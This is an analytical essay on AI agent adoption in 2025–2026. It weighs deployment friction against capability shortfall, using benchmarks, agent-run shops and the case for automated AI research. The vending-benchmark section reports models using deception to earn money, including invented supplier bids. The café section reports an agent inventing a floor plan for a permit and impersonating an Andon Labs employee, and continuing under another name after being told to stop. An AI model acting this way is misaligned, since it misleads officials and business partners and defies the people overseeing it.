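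Even a perfect score on GDPval wouldn't show that a model could do any of the 44 jobs it covers, because each task comes with a brief. In a real office, somebody has to notice that a report needs writing and know what belongs in it. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better when they got more context.

Still, a 40% win rate against experienced professionals makes it hard to argue that the AI of 2025 was useless outside coding. Firms with many well-defined tasks already had reason to try it, so obstacles to adoption probably explain part of why few firms used it widely.

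### Freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI tested agents on much larger pieces of work. Their study, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), used 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. The projects come from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Scale AI puts the median project at about 11.5 hours and $200. The average is 29 hours, so a few projects are very long.

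Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%, or six of 240 projects.

That score is the clearest evidence that agents lacked ability in 2025. The agents had the client's brief and files, and nobody had to approve their use, but they failed 39 out of 40 projects.

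Scores then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5 in July 2026. By then the researchers had also improved the agents' set-up. Each agent had up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and it revised its work after a second agent criticised it as a demanding client would. Some of the rise therefore probably came from the better set-up, which also makes it harder to blame the remaining failures on poor working conditions.

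The latest scores are from the November 10 ranking, reproduced in the Dutch news article *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the projects, or about 99. Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 21.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 20.8%.

The Center for AI Safety says that the score is doubling every three months. That fits the record so far, since the score rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, or four doublings, in about 13 months. But one more doubling would bring it to 83%, and a second would exceed the maximum of 100%. The November figure also depends heavily on one model, as every other model was near or below 20%.

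The value of these success rates to a client depends on cost. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project. At a success rate of 15.8%, that is up to $950 for each acceptable result, while the average project in the test paid about $600. If Fable 5.2 had the same limit, each acceptable result would cost at most about $360. These costs don't include the work of checking which results are acceptable.

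Checking agents' work is difficult. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match human evaluators on earlier models. On newer models, the judge was too lenient. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.25% and 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did.

For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator along with a malformed 3D model. Only someone who opened the 3D file would notice that the two didn't match. AI judges often miss such problems because, like the agents they grade, they are bad at operating professional software.

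This error gives a rough way to correct GDPval. The AI judge overstated the two models' odds of winning by a factor of about 2.5 to 3.3. Fable 5's 95% win rate on GDPval is odds of 19 to 1, and dividing by those factors leaves it beating professionals about 85 to 88% of the time. GDPval's graders may make larger or smaller errors, but the errors would have to be far larger for professionals to come out ahead.

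The Remote Labor Index also gives a reason not to apply METR's time horizons to work in general. The Center for AI Safety found that on freelance projects, unlike on METR's software tasks, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a project takes a human increased. In July, the models could not do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they finished in a few minutes some digital art that takes a person hours. So even if METR's trend reaches a work month in 2027, forecasters can't infer from it when agents will be able to do a month of an architect's work.

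The projects still leave out much of what freelancers do. Welingelichte Kringen points out that the test includes no client conversations, manual work or assignments lasting months. Agents do best at sound effects, logos, reports and looking things up, and worst at projects where many files must be consistent, such as house plans.

### Office projects with thousands of files

AA-Briefcase tests whether an agent can find out what a task requires when much of the information is in other people's messages. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes four simulated projects of several weeks each, in fields such as data science and corporate strategy. Professionals from companies including Google and McKinsey helped write them. The projects contain 91 tasks and nearly 2,000 source files, with more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. Some of the files contradict each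 other.

A rubric of pass-or-fail checks covers whether the agent followed the instructions, found the hidden requirements and reached the right conclusions. Fable 5 did best in June 2026 but passed every check on only about three of the 91 tasks (3%). On 31 tasks, no model passed more than half of the checks.

Passing every check is a harsh standard. If a task has 20 independent checks and a model passes each one 84% of the time, it will pass all 20 only 3% of the time. But the stronger models, as a group, were well below 84%. They passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the instructions, and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. The launch article gives no score for human professionals, so it doesn't show how often a good consultant would meet every requirement.

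The agent starts each task afresh, so its earlier decisions don't affect later tasks. This makes the test easier than the full month of work Wiblin describes, so the low score reflects worse on the agents.

Scores were also low under the same all-or-nothing rule on tests where the information was less scattered. Artificial Analysis reports that Fable 5 met every criterion on 14.2% of a set of legal assignments.

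Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, the newest ranking, puts Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with an Elo rating of 1811, ahead of July's Claude Opus 5 at 1653. These ratings show that newer models beat older ones, but not what share of the tasks they complete in full. Fable 5.2 ranks only third, though it got almost twice as many freelance projects right as any other model.

### A simulated vending machine

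Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, designed Vending-Bench 2. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It chooses the stock, sets prices and handles late deliveries and refund demands. It also bargains with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs, so nobody needs to judge the result.

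According to Wiblin, models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the record in August 2026 was $11,182, by Claude Opus 5.

Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, more than five times the record. It calculated this figure from a strategy it considers good, which would make $206 a day for 302 days, not from a person's actual score. Wiblin also notes that the best strategy is odd, because the agent has to talk suppliers into nearly giving the stock away and then sell only high-margin items such as family-sized bags of Doritos. A sensible person would step back and work out how to win, which the models mostly don't do, but few real shopkeepers would succeed with this strategy.

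The score also depends on how willing a model is to cheat. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 earned less than earlier models but behaved better. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had all used deception to make money, and Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers while setting the record. A model that earns less because it refuses to lie isn't less capable, so part of the gap to $63,000 may not be due to a lack of capability.

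### Real shops and real events

The same company has also put agents in charge of physical businesses. In 2025 it worked with Anthropic to let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office, to see whether a model could work for days or weeks without a person stepping in. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the experiment.

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with total sales of just over $14,000. The company stresses that this is sales, not profit (*Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). Andon Labs' staff could restock the machines and help with orders for a fee when an agent asked, although Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes the premise as a business run with no human input. Futurism reports that an agent with $1,000 at a newspaper's office bought a PlayStation 5, several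 bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

Wiblin gives figures for three more ambitious attempts, as of early July 2026. The first is the AI Village, where several models work together or alone on real errands. Over one to two years, they raised $2,000 for charity, sold $200 worth of merchandise, gained 98 newsletter subscribers and organised an event in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended. Earlier models lost track of what they were doing and needed people to step in. Newer ones need less help but spend too much time planning. The project has no score to compare between years because its organisers kept changing the models, the goals and the set-up.

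The other two are businesses that anyone can visit. In San Francisco, a Claude-based agent called Luna runs a shop for Andon Labs. Its bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Luna handles day-to-day operations fairly well but almost entirely neglects long-term strategy. It once ordered too many toilet seats for the bathroom and put the extras on sale.

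An agent called Mona runs a café in Stockholm. It hired two baristas, whom it manages over Slack, and arranged the electricity and broadband. It sometimes forgets to order food in time, and it bought 120 eggs although the café can't cook them. It applied for outdoor seating with an invented floor plan. It also posed as an Andon Labs employee to seek an alcohol licence, then did so again under another name after being told to stop.

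The café's balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, while it sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries. If that revenue went into the account, the café spent more than $26,000, some of which may have been one-time opening costs.

These losses are weak evidence that agents manage worse than people, because most new cafés fail under human owners too, and new shops usually lose money for a while. A fair comparison would need several human managers with similar premises and the same starting cash. Mona's mistakes are informative even without that comparison, because a human manager who invented a floor plan for the police or bought eggs that nobody could cook would probably lose the job. The paperwork that counts as friction didn't stop Mona from getting the café connected and open.

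### Is the gap narrowing?

By mid-2026, AI outperformed professionals on many tasks with a clear brief but was far behind them at running anything. For forecasting AGI, the size of that shortfall matters less than whether AI is catching up at the second kind of work. Wiblin thinks agents have gone "from catastrophic failure to mere failure" at messy work, but that no existing test can show whether they are improving faster or slower at it than at tasks with a clear brief.

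The answer depends partly on whether the gap is measured in dollars or as a ratio. On Vending-Bench 2, models went from about $62,000 short of the human estimate to about $52,000 short, closing only a sixth of the gap. The ratio of the human estimate to the models' result fell from 63 to less than six.

Odds make GDPval and the Remote Labor Index easier to compare, since both scores are percentages. The table shows the best model's odds of success, where 1 is an even chance:

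| Test | Autumn 2025 | Mid-2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 0.67 | at least 19 | no comparable figure |
| Remote Labor Index | 0.026 | 0.19 | 0.70 |

Up to mid-2026, agents' odds of success rose at least 28-fold on GDPval and about sevenfold on freelance projects, which suggests that they were improving faster on clean work than on messy work. By November the rise on freelance projects had reached 27-fold. But GDPval switched from human to AI graders during this time, and the freelance agents got better equipment, so part of each rise may come from these changes. Freelance projects also come with a written brief, so the results show that agents are getting much better at large, well-described pieces of work, which isn't the same as managing a café.

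AA-Briefcase offers a better comparison, because the same graders score checks of both kinds within one test. Every group of models did worse on checks that required more files, but Artificial Analysis found that the stronger models' scores fell less. If that holds for later models, the gap should shrink as models improve. Needing more files is only one form of messiness, though, and the agent can still find every answer in the files, whereas Luna's missing business strategy wasn't in any file.

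There are no repeated measurements yet of how well agents run whole businesses. Wiblin says that if Andon Labs' shops turned a profit and competed with human managers, he would see it as a big sign that AI was close to doing entire jobs. A simpler test would be to give each new model the same shop and cash and see whether it keeps the shop running longer than the previous model did.

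## Which observations tell deployment friction from capability shortfall?

Tests with the obstacles removed show that the agents of 2025 lacked ability, especially on long or vaguely described work. They can't show how much of the low use this explains, because real firms had obstacles as well. A forecaster outside those firms mostly sees usage counts, surveys, revenue and remarks by executives. Seven kinds of observation should come out differently depending on what kept use low:

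| Observation | If friction is the main cause | If shortfall is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| A better model ships and institutions stay the same | Use keeps rising at its old pace | Use jumps within weeks |
| Lone developers and start-ups against large firms | Small users are far ahead | Use is low everywhere |
| Repeat use after a trial | Few people try, and most of them stay | Many people try, and most of them stop |
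| Reasons for abandoning pilots | Approvals, data access, budgets, staff resistance | Errors, and the work of catching them |
| Spending | Firms that get through the obstacles spend more each month | Firms pay for trials and don't renew |
| Where uptake is highest | In lightly regulated work | In work that is easy to check, regulated or not |
| Supervision by experienced users | It falls with practice, even with the same model | It falls only when a better model arrives |

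The two columns describe pure cases, and most real users faced some of both.

### Does use jump when a better model ships?

A company's lawyers, security rules and databases don't change the week a new model comes out. If people suddenly start relying on agents after the release, the old model was probably what had held them back. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 came close to a test of this for coding agents, because developers could run it in Claude Code, which they had already had for months.

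Karpathy's change of mind is the best-known case. In October he told Patel that agents "just don't work". According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he complained that they were cognitively inadequate, had no functioning memory and couldn't reliably handle complex tasks on a computer. In November he still did about 80% of his coding by hand and 20% with agents, and in December those shares reversed. He called this the biggest change to how he worked in roughly two decades, and said that agents such as Claude and Codex had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". In a February post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

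One famous programmer's change of mind is weak evidence, but Wiblin describes tens of thousands of programmers reaching the same view that December. In John D. Cook's *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, a programmer estimates that agents helped with 20% of his coding in August 2025 and about 60% after the winter. Armin Ronacher, a well-known open-source developer, recalls in *A Year Of Vibes* (2025) that he was already using Claude Code "almost entirely hands-off" in June. Willison suggests that the models got only a little better, but enough to cross "an invisible capability line". If that line differs from one programmer's work to another's, a smoothly improving model will cross it for some in June and for many more in December.

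The experiment has a flaw because many programmers were on holiday in late December and had time to try new tools. A holiday effect should have faded in January, but Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9–10 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026. That is a pace of nearly 50-fold a year, compared with about tenfold in each of the two previous years. The acceleration matters because another tenfold year would have fitted either explanation. Wiblin puts the combined growth of Anthropic and OpenAI at an annualised 700%, so Anthropic wasn't simply taking customers from OpenAI. The revenue covers everything the companies sell, so it doesn't show how much came from coding.

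### Why didn't firm surveys jump too?

Surveys of firms show no such abrupt change. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks 200,000 businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, from the health-care consultancy Kent Applied, lists every reading. The share of all businesses using AI was 17.3% in mid-November 2025, 18.9% in early March 2026 and 24.6% in early October. It grew roughly twice as fast after March as over the winter, which could be a delayed effect of the better models, but single readings can move by more than a percentage point for no obvious reason.

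*The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) explains that the Census series is easy to misread because the Bureau has changed the question twice. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and after that about AI used in any business function. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart from the old series in which use by the largest firms had fallen from about 14% to 12%, which seemed to show that adoption had peaked. On the new question, about 30% of those firms reported using AI by February 2026 and 40.7% by October. The two sets of numbers aren't comparable, so nobody can say whether the dip was real. The second change came in October 2026, when a presidential order made the Bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

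Even a perfect version of this survey would probably have missed the change in December, because each business answers only yes or no to whether it uses AI. A software company whose staff used ChatGPT in October and handed most of their coding to agents in January counts as an AI user both times. In the information sector, which includes software publishers, AI use was about 40% in early May and had not changed significantly since December, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

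The Census data contain one good sign of friction. The Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, and their answers have been accurate. At the start of 2025, around 9% expected to use it, and the rate at the end of June was in line with that, according to a note from the Federal Reserve (2026). For the first half of 2026, more than 20% expected to use it, and 21.7% did at the end of June. Firms seem to have started using AI on schedule, whatever models came out in the meantime, as one would expect if the timing depended on budgets and approvals.

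McKinsey's 2026 survey, which asked specifically about agents, also showed gradual change. More large companies were scaling agents than a year earlier, but there was no increase among smaller ones.

The most quoted remark on the other side comes from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who told staff on July 2, 2026 that the "trajectory of the agentic development" over at least the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected". Reuters heard a recording, and its report appears in Aaj News' *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* (2026). Meta had reorganized around AI more than most firms. In May it laid off about 10% of its staff and moved some 7,000 people to AI teams, so habit and old job descriptions are less likely to explain the slow progress there than elsewhere.

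The remark is therefore some evidence of shortfall, but less than the headlines implied. Zuckerberg was comparing agents with what executives had expected in January and February, when they were "super optimistic" about tools like Claude Code. Agents can improve quickly and still disappoint people who planned on an acceleration. He also admitted that the reorganisation had been untidy and executives had got its timing wrong, which is friction Meta caused itself. He expected larger benefits within three to six months. It isn't clear whether he meant the agents' ability or Meta's success in using them.

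### Are people with few obstacles ahead?

The best evidence of friction is still Amodei's observation that large companies adopt Claude Code many months later than young startups, because both get the same product. Data on AI use in general seem to conflict with this. In October 2026, 40.7% of American firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four.

But counting a firm as a user if any employee brings in AI makes large firms look keener. Suppose each employee independently has a 1% chance of bringing AI into the business. A firm of three would then have a 3% chance of using AI and a firm of 250 would have a 92% chance, although their employees are equally keen. Choices about what to count also help to explain why surveys disagree so much. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms in four countries used AI,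 about four times the Census figure for the United States at the turn of the year.

A firm's age is a better guide than its size, because a new firm has no old systems to connect or procedures to rewrite. Yotzov and colleagues found higher use at younger firms. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* uses payment records to show that 1.6% of the small businesses that appeared in 2023 paid for an AI tool in their first month, rising to 4.1% for 2024 and 6.5% for 2025. The share grew quickly, but friction can't easily explain why the other 93.5% didn't pay, although some of them will have used free tools.

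Owners of very small firms are the most useful group for this question because they don't have to ask anyone's permission. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 former participants in its small-business training programme in August 2026. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of them use AI and that about three-quarters of those users have no formal policy on how employees may use it. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that only 18% use agents, though that figure may cover only the rural owners in the survey. The respondents had signed up for business training, so they are probably keener than most owners.

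So friction explains much of the difference between small and large users of coding agents, but much less of why most people who could start using a general agent now haven't. Some may not know what to use one for, and 77% of Goldman Sachs's respondents said more training and resources would help. But owners taught themselves to use chatbots quickly enough when they found them useful.

### Do people who try agents keep using them?

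Deployment friction mostly stops people from starting to use a product. Someone who has paid for an agent and tried it has already overcome most of that friction, so stopping suggests that it wasn't worth the trouble. Paying subscribers needed nobody's approval to use ChatGPT Agent, so the collapse in their use of it is stronger evidence of a capability shortfall than any survey of firms.

A good alternative explanation for ChatGPT Agent's loss of users is that people try new things out of curiosity. A product that replaced a task most people do twice a year would also lose its weekly users, even if it worked perfectly. But PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* found that 88% of small and medium-sized businesses had tried some kind of AI and 44% used it frequently, so about half of those that tried it made it a habit. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 63% of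 the owners who use AI do so every day. ChatGPT Agent, by comparison, kept less than a quarter of its peak audience. The measures differ, but the gap is big enough that curiosity alone probably doesn't explain it.

Regular use can also be very light. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of executives use AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Evidence of repeat use should therefore include hours or tasks as well as the number of active users.

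### Why do firms abandon pilots?

The most quoted figure on this is 95%. ITPro's *It's make-or-break for AI agents in 2026*, for example, says that 95% of generative AI projects fail to reach production. The figure comes from a July 2025 report by NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but that report measured something rather different.

MIT's 2025 report *The GenAI Divide* had as its headline that 95% of organisations were getting no measurable return from generative AI. For custom-built or specialised tools, it found that 60% of organisations had evaluated one, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into production. The 95% without such a tool in production therefore include 40% that never evaluated one and another 40% that evaluated one but never started a pilot. Among those that ran a pilot, one in four reached production, a low rate but well above 5%. General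 chatbots did much better, with nearly 40% of organisations reporting that they had deployed one. The report relies mainly on interviews with 52 organisations and a survey of 153 executives, and it covers generative AI as a whole, so it is weak evidence about agents in particular.

The report's reasons are more interesting than its percentage. It blamed tools that didn't retain feedback, adapt to context or fit into daily work, and played down regulation and infrastructure. This is similar to Patel's complaint about continual learning, and it is evidence of a capability shortfall. But NANDA develops technology for networks of AI agents, so it had an interest in finding that existing tools were the problem and that better agents would solve it.

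Other accounts give a mixture of reasons for failure. In the conference talks that Su and colleagues analysed, practitioners reported that some agents failed because they met no real business need. They also reported trouble connecting tools and memory, and errors that made users lose confidence in the agents. Gary Rivlin writes in a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint that a firm has to supply, among other things, the right data, permissions and guardrails, and people with defined roles to oversee a model before it does anything useful. The firm usually has to build all this from scratch. Some failed pilots may not have involved agents at all. The research firm Gartner estimates that only about 130 of the thousands of "agentic" products on sale are authentic, according to ITPro.

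Stated reasons are weak evidence, because the person explaining a failed pilot is often the person who chose it. Blaming unready data is easier than admitting to buying something that doesn't work, and suppliers prefer that explanation too. The analyst Benedict Evans says in Rivlin's article that a company rarely finds out which tasks a model is bad at until it has committed to using it. A project can then lose its funding because of an error rate that nobody had measured, and the failure will look like friction. Small firms may be more candid. According to JBizNews, nearly 82% of those with fewer than five employees, presumably counting only firms that don't use AI, told the Census Bureau that it was "not applicable" to their business. Some of these owners may be wrong, but they aren't citing deployment friction.

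### What does spending show?

A firm can say in a survey that it uses AI because one person drafts emails with a chatbot. Revenue is a better measure of how heavily people use AI, because paying a large bill every month takes more conviction. Revenue could still mislead if the laboratories were selling below cost, but Wiblin reports that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026. Customers were paying perhaps twice what it cost to serve them, and they were paying more every month.

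Chip prices support the same conclusion. Computing has become about 30% cheaper a year over the past decade. But since December 2025, the price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, has risen by half, even though much better chips are available and the world's supply of AI computing triples every year. Demand seems to have grown even faster than supply.

Willison relays stories of companies surprised by the size of the AI bills their own staff had run up. Friction should instead leave firms with licences that hardly anyone uses. Together with the Census expectations, this suggests that firms adopted AI at about the pace they had planned, but that their staff then used it far more than planned.

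Spending is also very uneven. Of the AI-using small-business owners in the Goldman Sachs survey, 73% pay nothing or less than $100 a month. Total spending is growing fast because of a minority of heavy users, which could mean that AI is useful for a few kinds of work and not capable enough for most. It could also mean that friction has eased only for software teams, so spending is weak evidence for either explanation until someone breaks it down by type of work. The hundreds of billions of dollars that technology companies are investing in data centres don't help either, because that money reflects what suppliers expect customers to do.

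### Does uptake follow regulation or ease of checking?

In the United States, finance and health care use AI more than retail does, the reverse of what we would expect if rules and liability were the main obstacle. In early May 2026, 33.9% of firms in finance and insurance used AI, against about 14% in retail and 19.8% overall, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. Health care and social assistance has stayed just above the national rate since November 2025, though Kent Applied calculates that its lead shrank from 2.9 percentage points to 1.8.

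Ease of checking doesn't predict these figures well either. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a longer Census questionnaire answered by about 117,000 businesses, around 10% of those asked. Among firms that use AI, 52% use it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT. No program can check a marketing slogan, but a person can judge one in seconds, and a bad one does no harm if nobody publishes it. Most of this is chatbot use, where a person reads each answer and can check it quickly.

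Agents are a fairer test because they take many steps before anyone checks their work. Their progress does follow checkability, since coding agents took off first and by a wide margin. Wiblin says that METR and many others consider the density of feedback the best single predictor of where AI improves fastest. But coding is also about the least regulated skilled work, so its success fits both columns of the table.

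Friction and shortfall are easiest to tell apart in work where they predict different rates of adoption. Planning an event or running a small shop needs few permits, but the results are hard to check, and agents do both badly in public trials. Banks and hospitals have strict rules about who can see invoices and contracts, but a program can verify most of the work of checking one against the other. If agents spread quickly through invoice checking at regulated firms while event planners still ignore them, capability shortfall was the main cause of the 2025 gap. Nobody seems to have published figures on agent use that separate these two kinds of work.

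### How closely do experienced users watch?

People who are new to a tool check it more than they need to, out of habit or nerves. If that were the only reason people supervised agents, experienced users would stop. Ronacher reports that he had almost stopped supervising them in June 2025, with models that others were still calling useless that October, so some of the supervision in 2025 came from inexperience.

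Karpathy was at least as experienced and still supervised his agents closely. In January 2026, when agents were writing most of his code, he advised anyone whose code mattered to "watch them like a hawk". The mistakes had changed from broken syntax to subtle conceptual errors, such as building on a wrong assumption without checking it. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* discusses a later interview in which Karpathy described correcting agents less and trusting them more since December. The same person supervised less after the models improved, as the shortfall column predicts.

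By September 2026, Anthropic had shifted much of its supervision of Claude's code to programs. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote in a post that Willison quotes that production code by Claude "should have a higher bar" than code by people. To maintain that standard, Anthropic uses large numbers of tests, automated code and security reviews, and programs that test the software with random inputs every day. Programs can check software this way, but a consultant who delegates a strategy report has nothing equivalent, so the consultant's reading time doesn't shrink in the same way.

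Most firms haven't got near this point. Bonney and colleagues found that 66% of firms that use AI use it only to help people with tasks, and that 71% of the firms that have replaced any tasks with AI have replaced only a small number.

### Why better ability looks like less friction

Several of these observations pointed both ways, partly because friction and shortfall affect each other. Suppose a job takes a programmer 60 minutes by hand. Describing it to an agent takes 5 minutes and checking the result takes 20. If the agent fails, the programmer does the whole job by hand. With a success rate s, delegating takes on average

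25 + 60 × (1 − s) minutes

which beats 60 minutes once s is above about 42%. Now put the same programmer in a large company whose security rules add 20 minutes to every delegated job. The agent has to succeed more than 75% of the time before it saves any effort.

Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time, and a programmer working alone uses it but a programmer at a company with security rules doesn't. The company programmer would use it if the company dropped those rules, which makes the cause friction, or if the agent succeeded 80% of the time, which makes the cause a capability shortfall. Both explanations are true, so the question of which is the "real" cause has no answer. A forecaster can still ask whether the rules or the success rate is likely to change first, and by how much.

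More capable agents also reduce friction. If a better model's work takes 10 minutes to check instead of 20, the company programmer saves time even at a 70% success rate and with the security rules in place (53 minutes against 60). An agent that can navigate a badly organised file system needs less integration, and one that rarely does damage is easier for a security team to approve. So as agents improve, firms will report fewer obstacles in surveys, even if the rules stay the same.

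The main limit on deployment can change from capability shortfall to friction. After December, Karpathy wrote that the models' intelligence suddenly felt well ahead of everything around it, including integrations, tools and the way organisations work. For his kind of programming, shortfall was the tighter limit in October, but friction was by January. The same change could happen in other jobs, in which case slow adoption in 2027 would point to friction more than it did in 2025.

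### Which observations are worth the most?

A jump after a model release is the best of the seven observations because it lets us compare the same people in the same institutions a few weeks apart. A jump shows that the earlier model fell short. The absence of one is less informative, because it could mean that the new model still falls short, that friction is large, or that the survey can't measure what changed, as with the Census question.

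Repeat use is the next most useful observation. We can measure it without waiting for a new model release, and people who have already tried a product have got past most of the friction. Comparing small users with large ones is almost as useful if both have the same product, but nearly useless if it only counts firms that use any AI at all. Comparing checkability with regulation would be an excellent test if anyone collected the right data. Firms' spending, experts' descriptions of supervision and managers' stated reasons can each support an explanation that the other observations have already made likely, but I would not change a forecast much based on any one of them alone.

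The reverse experiment would change the institutions and keep the model the same. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a study of euro-area firms that came close to this. When firms learned how much their competitors had already invested in AI, they raised their own planned investment by nearly 2 percentage points. No model had improved, so not knowing what rivals had invested had been a form of friction, though apparently a modest one.

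For general agents, the more trustworthy evidence from 2025 mostly points to capability shortfall. Subscribers who didn't need an employer's approval tried ChatGPT Agent and stopped using it, and small-business owners who use chatbots every day mostly don't use agents. The evidence for 2026 is less clear. Wiblin says that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for work other than coding, brought agents to "millions and millions more" people, but he doesn't say how many of them kept using it. The most useful figure that OpenAI or Anthropic could publish is the share of lapsed users who return after each new model and are still using the agent three months later.

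## Does broad adoption matter if AI research is automated first?

Many forecasters who expect AGI before 2030 think it will come from AI systems taking over the work of building better AI systems, rather than from automating office work. They expect this to happen inside a few companies that can use their own tools as soon as those tools work. If it does, adoption by anyone else matters little in the meantime, and weak sales of general agents in 2025 are poor evidence about when AGI will arrive.

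The scenario *AI 2027* is the best-known version of this route. In it, AI systems fully automate AI research and development during 2027, and each generation then designs a better successor. Wiblin notes that when its writers published it, they expected a superhuman coder to arrive about a year and a half later than it does in the story.

Sarma and colleagues separate disagreement about how fast AI will improve after reaching human level from disagreement about how fast it will change the economy. A forecaster can expect rapid improvement inside the labs and slow adoption outside them. In that case, outsiders would see little until a company released its systems, so low adoption wouldn't show that AGI was far away.

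### What the argument assumes

The argument needs all of the following to hold:

1. AI companies adopt their own agents without the friction that slows their customers.
2. AI research mostly needs skills that agents are already gaining, such as coding, or agents soon gain the rest.
3. Each improvement speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of the problems slows it down.
4. The companies can keep improving their models quickly with the chips they have.
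5. Faster AI research produces general ability, and not only better coding and mathematics.
6. Investors and customers pay for the work until it succeeds.

The first assumption is the safest. A laboratory's own engineers can fix whatever breaks, and Wiblin reports Anthropic's figure that Claude wrote 80% of the company's merged code by mid-2026. But staff or regulators may want people to keep making the decisions after AI can make them. The other five assumptions are all disputed.

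### Why faster coding is not faster research

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much a faster part speeds up the whole. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose that coding is 40% of AI research and agents make it ten times faster. A project that took 100 days, 40 of them coding, now takes 60 + 4 = 64 days, which is 1.56 times faster. If coding took no time at all, the project would still take 60 days, so the speedup can never exceed 1.67.

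Coding also takes only 4 of the remaining 64 days, so even a much better coding agent would now save very little time. This is why Wiblin warns against reading METR's time horizons as a countdown to automated research. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would necessarily work twice as fast if they could instantly get all the code they wanted.

The maximum gain depends on how much of the work AI can't speed up. *AI's most important number has never been measured* applies the law to knowledge work in general. If humans must do a fifth of the work, the maximum gain is fivefold, and if they must do a tenth, it is tenfold. The paper objects that published estimates of this share come from studies of how people spend their time now, and that none measures the minimum share humans must do. The same objection applies to the 40% in the example. A researcher who thinks hard about which of ten ideas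 to try because coding is slow could try all ten if coding took almost no time, and some of that thinking would become unnecessary.

Trying all ten uses ten times the chips, though. To speed up research severalfold, AI would still have to do most of the non-coding work, such as choosing questions and deciding which results to believe. These tasks are messy and have slow feedback, like the ones general agents failed at in 2025. Nobody knows how good AI has to be at them. Wiblin asks whether it needs a star researcher's insight, or very many fast workers who are only adequate at parts of the job would be enough.

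### When does the loop feed itself?

A machine that could design better machines wouldn't necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that there would "unquestionably" be one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that because ideas get harder to find, each machine might be better than the last and still take longer to produce its successor.

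Economists state the condition for accelerating progress in terms of algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing a developer needs to train a model to a given level. By one measure, the computing needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency lets those chips do the work of twice as many automated researchers. Progress then accelerates only if each doubling of research input more than doubles efficiency.

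Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls this number the returns to R&D. If twice the input gives twice the efficiency, the returns are 1, and if it gives four times the efficiency, they are 2. The table shows a simple case in which the first doubling takes four months and twice as many researchers work twice as fast:

| Returns to R&D | Time for each successive doubling (months) | Gain after a year |
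|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 2.8, 2, 1.4, 1, 0.7 | 64-fold |
| 1 | 4, 4, 4 | 8-fold |
| 0.5 | 4, 8 | 4-fold |

With returns of 0.5, progress slows, but the first year still brings a fourfold gain. That is about the ordinary pace, since current estimates of algorithmic progress range from threefold to tenfold a year.

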